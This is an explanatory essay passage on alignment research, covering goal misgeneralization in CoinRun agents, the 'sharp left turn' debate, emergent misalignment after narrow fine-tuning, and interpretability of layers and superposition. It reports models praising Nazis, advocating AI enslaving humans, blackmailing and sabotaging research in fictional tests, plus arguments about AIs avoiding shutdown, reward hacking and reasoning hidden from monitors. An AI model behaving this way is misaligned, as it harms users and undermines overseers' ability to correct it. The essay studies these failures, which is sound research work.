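The remedy worked because the researchers knew what to vary. CoinRun already generated a wide range of levels to encourage generalization, but none of them separated the coin from the right-hand end. In a similar maze game, an agent trained to find cheese kept heading for the upper right corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line, and nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the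 gem 89 percent of the time.

The agents did not have a single, clearly defined wrong goal either. Each had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials. The agent also missed randomly placed coins less often than it would have if it couldn't see them, so it had not learned to ignore them completely. These results support Belrose and Pope's doubt that training installs one goal in one place, and show that an agent can competently do the wrong thing without such a goal.

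The agents in these experiments were small and learned everything from one game. A language model's training data includes a great deal about what people want, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how often its goals will misgeneralize.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

The same ambiguity exists in language models that have no obvious goal. For *Position* (2024), Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues trained a transformer on strings such as aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model prompts that already broke the order rule, such as abaa, and checked whether its completions still made the numbers equal. The trained model did this 43.7 percent of the time, while the untrained model never did.

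They also trained two other models, one with helpful extra examples of such prompts and one with misleading ones. All three models reached the lowest possible test loss, but they made the numbers equal at very different rates. Test loss doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over strings from the original distribution, where prompts like abaa never occur.

Rare prompts cause almost the same problem. If some kind of prompt accounts for one token in a billion and a model's loss there is 10 nats higher, its average loss rises by only 0.00000001 nats. Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result for in-context learning, that two models' predictions can be almost indistinguishable on average even though only one of the models can learn from the examples in a long prompt.

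A model's behaviour in situations its tests don't cover therefore depends on inductive bias, as Steinhardt argued about deceptive alignment. In this experiment the bias was partly helpful, since nothing in the loss rewarded the model for making the numbers equal after a bad start. Nobody has shown that it would also help with honesty or obedience.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicts something like the CoinRun failure on a much larger scale. He expects an AI to eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, without specific training for its most impressive feats. He thinks its good behaviour will break down at the same time, and he calls this combination a "sharp left turn".

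His main reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning, so many parts of training push a model towards general competence. He sees no comparable push towards the goals its developers intended. A very capable planner with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, which would work against whatever training had taught it about accepting shutdown.

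The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* explains the difference with an example. Suppose a model has learned to start its answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2. If it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the mistake and correct it. Suppose instead that training has left it with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. No calculation fails because of that desire. The model may notice the desire, but will judge it by the values it already has. The essay argues that overfitting is not the main obstacle, because a model could fully understand what its trainers wanted and still have learned to want something else.

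This is a good argument that flawed values won't be corrected automatically, but it doesn't establish how flawed they will be initially. A model that wanted to have the values its developers intended would have a reason to look for its own flaws, but, as the essay points out, developers would first have to instil that desire.

Soares also compares AI training with evolution, as a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay did. He notes that people invented condoms even after learning that evolution had selected them for leaving descendants.

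Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. He argues that humanity rose suddenly because culture preserved learning that would otherwise have been lost. AI developers have no similar loss to overcome, because they already spend most of their computing power on training the model itself.

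Pope also denies that people today resemble a trained model in a new environment. Each person's brain learns afresh in the modern world, so he considers ancient and modern humans two separate training runs. His reply greatly weakens evolution as evidence, but it doesn't affect the argument about self-correction, which doesn't depend on evolution.

He accepts that progress could still speed up abruptly if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data. He thinks AIs gathering their own data is the riskier of the two, because data shape a model's values more than its architecture does. He argues that alignment would mostly survive, listing eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability and expecting none of the techniques to clash badly with any of the advances. Most of those advances are fairly modest, such as more efficient training, so the list is weaker evidence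 about a fundamental change in how models learn.

Beren Millidge argues that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. His reason, as Steven Byrnes summarises it in the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, is that it is usually easier to know what one wants than to know how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one. A model that has learned human preferences could likewise apply them to actions far beyond its present abilities.

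Byrnes thinks the two sides make different assumptions about how independently an AI works. Scientists generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without limit. An AI that did this by itself would keep creating new options, causing its own distribution shift. Experiments would keep correcting its beliefs, but nothing would correct its values. If people stay involved, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, which makes Millidge's argument more convincing. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects developers to build AIs that work without this supervision.

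His diagnosis seems right, and it implies that whether skills or values fail first is partly a matter of choice. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can go beyond existing knowledge, but they don't settle the dispute, because a proof checker can do the selecting in mathematics and Byrnes was more concerned with fields where the AI has to rely on its own judgement.

### Good behaviour can carry over too

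In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads beyond the subject in which a model learned it. They replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, in which training rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. On 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking, this model did better than one trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computation.

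When the conversations covered many subjects, the model beat its comparison on 44 of 53 evaluations and was significantly worse on three. Its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Narrow training can also spread bad behaviour, as in emergent misalignment, so the values a model learns are not always confined to situations like its training examples.

These results count against the view that trained values are always too shallow to carry over. They are weaker evidence against Soares, because the new subjects still involved familiar kinds of conversation and the models had no new abilities. Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, since he expects the breakdown to come only with the leap in ability. He admits this is inconvenient, because sceptics may get no convincing warning until it is too late. His prediction therefore has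 to rest mainly on arguments, since experiments on current models can provide little evidence for it.

### Asking for help

Plaut's 2026 agenda bases a broader approach to safety on distribution shift. He reasons that developers presumably wouldn't release a system that behaved harmfully in training, so if it does so later, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. He lists exceptions, such as problems too rare to show up in training and harm that arises only when several agents interact. Deceptive alignment fits his account, since the relevant difference is whether anyone is supervising the model.

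More varied training can't remove every such difference. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. He therefore wants agents to recognise when they are uncertain and then ask for help or do something safe.

He and his colleagues tried this in CoinRun by letting the agent hand control to a mentor who knew the real goal. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Moving the small coin hardly changes the image the agent sees, even though it completely changes what the agent should do. The two best methods were asking whenever the agent had low confidence in its next move and asking with a fixed probability at every step. With a 1 percent probability per step,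 an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39 percent chance of asking for help, while one that has missed the coin and is still playing after 300 steps has a 95 percent chance of having asked.

Plaut calls the success of these methods moderate at best. Asking at every step works in CoinRun because running to the wrong place does no damage, so help can arrive late. Asking would not protect a vase that the robot breaks on its first move. A deceptive agent might also avoid asking. Plaut accepts this objection and intends his approach for use during training, to produce agents that are unsure of their objective and so have a reason to ask.

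## Does narrow training change only narrow behaviour?

Narrow training often has broad effects, and researchers can only partly predict when. A few thousand examples of bad medical advice can lead a language model to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, so it is wrong to assume as a general rule that a small fine-tuning set changes behaviour mainly near its own examples. It is also unsafe to assume that good behaviour taught in one setting will spread to others, since thousands of examples of good behaviour may improve little beyond the situations they depict.

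The intuition that narrow training changes only narrow behaviour is reasonable, because a fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the pretraining data and its examples seem to contain no information about other tasks. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to write code might therefore check only the code afterwards. The same intuition can also cause alarm, because it suggests that safety training on conversations won't affect how a model behaves as an agent.

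### Models trained on insecure code

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour outside that task. In the best-known example, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans or recommended fraud as a way to make money. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original GPT-4o almost never gave them.

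The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. The model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. They named the effect emergent misalignment, which means broadly bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several variations on the experiment:

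| Training data | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, 6,000 examples | Strong |
| Insecure code, 500 examples | Little |
| Secure code for the same requests | None |
| Insecure code that users requested for educational purposes | None |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Strong with the trigger, none without it |

The educational version is the most informative control. The assistant's answers are the same as in the main experiment, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The difference is that the assistant harms an unsuspecting user in the main experiment and does what the user asked in the educational version.

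A later experiment on base models, which have had no post-training, also suggests that it matters whether the bad behaviour is attributed to the assistant. The measured probability of a misaligned answer was 58 percent when the training format attributed the insecure code to an "assistant", and under 6 percent when it attributed the code to a second user. In some models, bad advice in a prompt similarly causes broad misalignment only when it appears as the assistant's own earlier answers.

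*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a milder interpretation, that fine-tuning may have broken the model's self-restraint without giving it bad aims. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model gave an answer about making kindness mandatory and setting up "empathy centers". That answer alone is weak evidence, because most of the original model's answers were harmless too.

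Betley and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that training on insecure code only removes a model's restraint. They compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, which had been trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet it also gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often. If it had only lost its restraint, it should have done worse than the jailbroken model on both kinds of prompt.

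Before publishing, the researchers asked AI safety experts to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The experts rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) notes that this survey was preregistered and that the experts failed to predict the result. Rating surprise is not quite the same as forecasting, but the experts answered before the results were public, so hindsight can't have influenced them. Their failure is a good reason to distrust unaided guesses about how fine-tuning will generalize, whether the guesses are reassuring or alarming.

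### Why the broad solution wins

Soligo and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice in about 60 percent of its answers to medical questions, and about 40 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal, and found this surprisingly difficult.

Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not teach the model to give bad advice only on medicine. Broad misalignment appeared even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. It disappeared with twelve good examples for each bad one, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time. Training repeatedly on a handful of bad examples could produce a narrow effect, though a much weaker one.

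The method that worked added a penalty while the model trained on the medical examples. The penalty grew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and the original model's answers on other subjects. The trained model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could look narrow but become broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up what it had learned, so training had suppressed the general solution without removing it.

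To compare the narrow and general solutions, the researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small addition to the model. This was either a single vector added to the model's internal state or a LoRA adapter, which is a compact set of changes to the weight matrices. The size, or norm, of the addition is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

They measured efficiency as the loss a solution reaches for a given norm. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical training data at each norm. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow solution did at any of these norms, and typically did so with a smaller norm.

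They measured stability by adding noise. If x is the learned addition and y is noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is:

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

If x and y have the same length, x′ has that length too and differs from x only in direction. With ε = 0.3, x′ keeps about 95 percent of x. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's. In another test, when the researchers removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

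The difference in loss is partly expected, because adding a penalty can't improve the best possible fit to the medical data. The results for norm and noise are more informative because they show that a narrow change in behaviour can take a larger change in the weights than a broad one. An inductive bias towards small weights would then favour the broad change, although most people would have called the narrow one simpler.

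One of the researchers suggested that a faulty "only if medical" condition could be costly. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so rare but confident mistakes are expensive. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives each token of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.6 when the condition works, but only 0.001 when it fails to recognise a medical question. If that happens 5 percent of the time, the narrow model's average loss is:

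0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.83

The narrow model does better on 95 percent of the questions but has the higher loss overall. It would have the lower loss only if the condition failed less than about 3 percent of the time.

A reader doubted that the condition would fail so often, because models recognise medical questions easily and treating doubtful cases as medical wouldn't make a model want to invite Hitler to dinner. The reader suggested instead that training finds a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a complicated one. The researcher had offered the faulty condition only as a possible explanation and had not yet tested it. Neither suggestion explains why pretraining gives models such a broad and efficient concept of misalignment.

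GPT-4o wrote the bad medical advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so the artificial data could have made the effect stronger. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment. The highest-rated answers also caused some, though less, which suggests that fine-tuning on any content may partly erase earlier safety training. The researchers also tried several learning-rate schedules, and none led to a clearly narrower solution that fitted the training data equally well.

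### How robust is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused broad misalignment, as in earlier work. Only 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned after further training on risky advice.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. Response length therefore explains the apparent cure but not the original misalignment. The paper's title suggests a stronger criticism than this evidence supports. The evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, but it does count against the idea that a few good examples can permanently repair a model.

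A different worry is that fine-tuning makes models less competent, and that judges mistake the resulting errors for malice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested for this with eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated:

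shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relationship to model size. When the researchers trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero.

Loss of ability probably explains part of the highest score, because Ministral's results on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and had a shift of only 0.217, and most of the other models lost little or none. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training method more than the model's values, since the adapters changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they don't know how much the results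 vary between runs.

The benchmark also shows that a single overall rate can miss differences in specific behaviours. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original study, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Emergent misalignment is therefore a real effect of fine-tuning, but its strength and form vary too much to generalise from one model's result to all of them.

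### Does good behaviour spread too?

Good behaviour can spread as well, as it did when OpenAI rewarded truthfulness and caution in conversations about health. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training achieve this. Their tests put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They compared several sets of training data:

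| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action in situations almost the same as the tests helped surprisingly little. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user about a dilemma helped far more, although the assistant didn't face the dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment, where training on situations like the tests had not helped.

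The quality of the advice mattered as well as its subject. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods work, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

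OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a similar idea. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the right action, and a second copy on documents in which they choose the wrong one. After further training in reasoning, the copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. They showed no consistent difference in conversations, and neither differed clearly on agent tasks from a model trained on no such documents.

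The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI's documents described particular choices, and the company left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Anthropic's documents described a whole character, and some safety training followed. That combination may matter, because *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical alignment training can give two models different values if they first trained on different descriptions of their intended character.

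Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update was written for a different Anthropic team, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The earlier successes came from methods that Kutasov and colleagues selected after trying many variants, so Lindsey's report doesn't contradict them, but it suggests that those successes are a poor guide to what an ordinary attempt achieves.

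### What predicts how far a change spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to predict which unrelated prompts will draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. They averaged a model's internal activity on the training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 unrelated prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closest drew the most harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

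The researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, which makes the spread look more predictable than it is for a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues also used internal activity to predict the results for individual prompts, and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation. Rewording a prompt or adding a random token to it could greatly change how harmful the answers were, but Li and colleagues found that distance did not predict these changes.

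The format of the training examples also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. This may be why insecure code has weaker effects than bad medical advice, which looks more like the test questions.

Researchers disagree about whether all these models share one internal mechanism. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets represented misalignment as nearly the same direction in their internal activity. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, but found that the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. When they removed a medical model's own direction, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but when they instead removed a direction taken from an insecure-code model, the medical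 model's rate rose to 15.3 percent. A fix developed for one kind of misalignment can therefore make another kind worse.

Fine-tuning on data that isn't harmful can also change behaviour broadly. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and the models' views shifted on unrelated topics. A developer who screens a dataset only for harmful content would not catch such data.

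Because of these findings, a developer can't infer from the narrow subject of a fine-tuning set that the model is otherwise unchanged. Testing the model on a few unrelated questions isn't enough either, because Domingues and colleagues cite work in which common remedies hid misalignment until a particular context triggered it. They also cite studies in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment, so a model trained with a flawed scoring program may learn more than how to cheat on that program.

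Small lapses in training don't always make a model malicious. The insecure-code effect disappeared when users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, and some models barely changed. These experiments also don't show scheming, since the models openly gave malicious answers to ordinary questions and gave harmless answers to the same questions on other attempts. They do show that training can teach something much broader than its examples, which is one premise of the argument for scheming.

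The experiments used different models, data and tests, so they can't settle whether bad behaviour spreads more easily than good. The intuition that narrow training changes only narrow behaviour is still a useful warning when developers train on cases that resemble their own safety test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and its blackmail rate reached near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods.

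## Do networks build ideas layer by layer, from simple to abstract?

Image networks and language models both roughly follow this pattern, tending to represent surface details in early layers and more abstract properties in later ones. But the layers of a language model all add to one shared total, deleting any single layer usually does little harm, and single neurons rarely stand for single ideas. The intuition is a poor guide to how researchers could interpret a model, how deeply post-training changes it and which goals it learns first.

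### Edges, textures and objects

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus identified the patterns in photographs that activated particular units of a network trained on ImageNet. Units in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the last layers to dog faces and whole objects. In the same year Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained a network on half of ImageNet's classes and reused its first layers in a network for the other half. The first two layers worked almost as well for the new classes as for the old, while later layers transferred less well.

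Language models seemed to follow a similar order. In 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues found that information about parts of speech appeared in earlier layers of BERT than information about who did what to whom. This order held on average, but individual sentences could depart from it.

Two other results from 2019 complicated this account. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw a cat, but networks trained on ImageNet usually classified it as an elephant. Their late layers recognised objects largely by texture, which the hierarchy places near the bottom.

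Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, the labels looked like mistakes. A new network trained only on these images still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Images therefore contain patterns that predict the right class but people can't see. A neat progression from edges to textures to dog faces may include only the network features people can recognise.

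### A shared stream

In the image network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, each layer received only the output of the layer before it. A transformer has a residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that passes through the whole network. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP is the small network in each layer that, unlike attention, processes each token separately. Because each layer only adds to the output of earlier layers, a late layer can use what any earlier layer added without the layers in between having to process it.

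The residual stream makes transformers tolerant of losing a layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected a transformer's predictions. Earlier work had found the same for image networks with a residual stream, but not for those without one.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, except that deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping did less harm than deleting, so the order of neighbouring layers often matters little.

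These percentages refer to single tokens. If a damaged model keeps 95 percent of its predictions and the changes are independent, it will reproduce a 100-token answer unchanged about 0.6 percent of the time. Mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil the result, is the main exception to the robustness that several groups have found.

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features, moving from grammar towards meaning. From about the middle of the network, layers turn these features into predictions for the next token, and the last layers remove features that are no longer useful. The middle of a language model is therefore more abstract than the end, which has to produce a specific token.

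Newer evidence supports the first half of this sequence. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how different models represent the same text. In the first layer, the models' representations matched almost as closely for sentences with scrambled words as for intact ones. In later layers, the match for scrambled sentences weakened, while paraphrases moved closer to the originals. However, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the stages differ between models, with a three-stage pattern in a Qwen3 model and a different profile in Llama 3.1.

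### Do deeper models think in more steps?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found little sign that extra layers allow extra steps of reasoning in Llama 3.1 70B, although a hierarchy suggests they would. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the network, the layers after it computed almost the same thing as before, and predictions for later tokens hardly changed. The late layers still mattered for the current token, which suggests that each refines the prediction more or less independently. The model also didn't use later layers more for harder mathematics problems or questions with more steps.

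They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. The samples were small, with ten problems in most experiments and 20 for each level of difficulty.

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measures how much of a layer's output exists only because an earlier layer ran. Suppose the residual stream holds the number 1, one layer adds 2, and the next adds the square of whatever it reads. The second layer adds 3² = 9 if the first has run and 1² = 1 if it hasn't. The difference, 8, is the joint part, which is 0.89 of the 9 that the layer actually adds. If the second layer always added 5, the joint part would be zero.

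For longer groups of layers, the joint part is what remains after subtracting everything that smaller groups can explain. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the joint part rose from 0.30 before training to 0.54 after it for neighbouring pairs, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The value can exceed 1 because the parts may partly cancel. In every model and for every group size, deleting the joint part did more damage than deleting a random change of the same size.

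The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Kim and Lim found that joint computation ended up concentrated in fairly early layers of the smallest Pythia model they tested, and Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of the network merely refines predictions. Training seems to make layers depend on one another, but not every layer adds a new level of abstraction.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced individual steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model internally represented Texas and then used that representation to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time, so the two-step route through Texas hadn't replaced it.

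The same study found that Claude planned ahead in some poems. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line of a couplet, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Searching every layer at only the last word would have missed where the plan formed. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

These experiments don't show a limit on how much reasoning models can do without writing it out. Csordás and colleagues suggested that models make up for their limited use of depth by writing out intermediate steps, which would reassure people who hope to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. But Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

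### More features than neurons

Even where layers follow an order, it may not be possible to interpret their neurons one at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied small networks that had to compress many features into a few numbers and then recover them. When each feature was rare, the networks stored more features than they had neurons by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

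In a simple example, a network stores five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To check whether a feature is present, the network measures how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction. If each feature is an arrow of length 1, the overlap between neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and between features two corners apart it is cos 144° ≈ −0.81.

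| Features present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set anything negative to zero. If only feature 1 is present, this leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. If features 1 and 3 are both present, only the reading for feature 2 stays above zero, even though feature 2 is absent.

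Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.1 percent of inputs, compared with 81 percent if each is present in half of them. When features were frequent, the toy networks stored only the two most important ones, at right angles.

The example also shows why single neurons can mislead. Suppose one of the two neurons measures position along the direction of feature 1. A value of 0.31 could mean that feature 1 is weakly present, or that feature 2 or feature 5 is fully present. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are common in language models, and superposition is a leading explanation.

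### Storing examples instead of features

What a network stores in this way depends on how much data it is trained on. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of toy network on datasets of different sizes. Each example combined about ten of 10,000 possible features, and the network had two dimensions to store it in.

With few training examples, the network stored the individual examples, which lay at the corners of a regular polygon, while the features formed a messy scatter. With many thousands of examples, it stored five of the general features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these extremes, test error rose to a peak and then fell, a form of double descent.

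Two outside researchers replicated the main pattern. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found that the general features appeared when each occurred at least about ten times in the data. When he repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four general features, in place of the fifth.

This gives a concrete picture of how a network could generalise and memorise at once, and of why duplicated text is so easy to extract from language models. It doesn't show that language models store passages this way. Henighan and colleagues called their theory naive and left open whether it applies to real models. Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote *More findings on memorization and double descent* and carried out the other replication, hoped such work would help researchers detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates.

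### Can researchers read a model from the bottom up?

If every neuron stood for one idea and every layer combined the ideas below it, researchers could in principle inspect a model piece by piece and look for deception near the top. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Researchers already had ways of separating overlapping features, so his hope didn't depend on networks being organized this neatly.

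Lindsey and colleagues used one such method. They trained a substitute for Claude's MLP layers that had 30 million features, many of them interpretable, and tested its explanations by changing the original model. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they captured only a small part of the mechanism.

That is impressive as research but weak grounds for certifying a model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden plan, and that the tools would reveal such a plan a quarter of the time. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to about 7.7 percent. Finding a plan and showing that altering it changes the model's behaviour would be far stronger evidence.

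Two leading teams have since stopped making complete understanding their main aim. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey wrote that his team at Anthropic now prioritises present-day safety work, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

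Reading particular layers is still useful for this purpose. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", which applies one linear map at each layer to list the concepts the model represents there. In preliminary tests, it identified the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Neither method requires each neuron to represent a single concept or the layers to run strictly from simple to abstract.

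Reading language models neuron by neuron rests on a false assumption. The assumption behind reading them layer by layer is sounder, but a clean result from a few layers doesn't rule out a mechanism spread over many layers and tokens.

### Is post-training a thin top layer?

In image recognition, developers often kept a network's early layers and retrained only the last ones. This makes it easy to imagine the post-training of language models as a similarly shallow change, one that adjusts a model's manners and leaves the rest of what pretraining produced intact. People who imagine it this way can be alarmed, because a shallow change might be easy to undo, or reassured, because it leaves little room for new goals.

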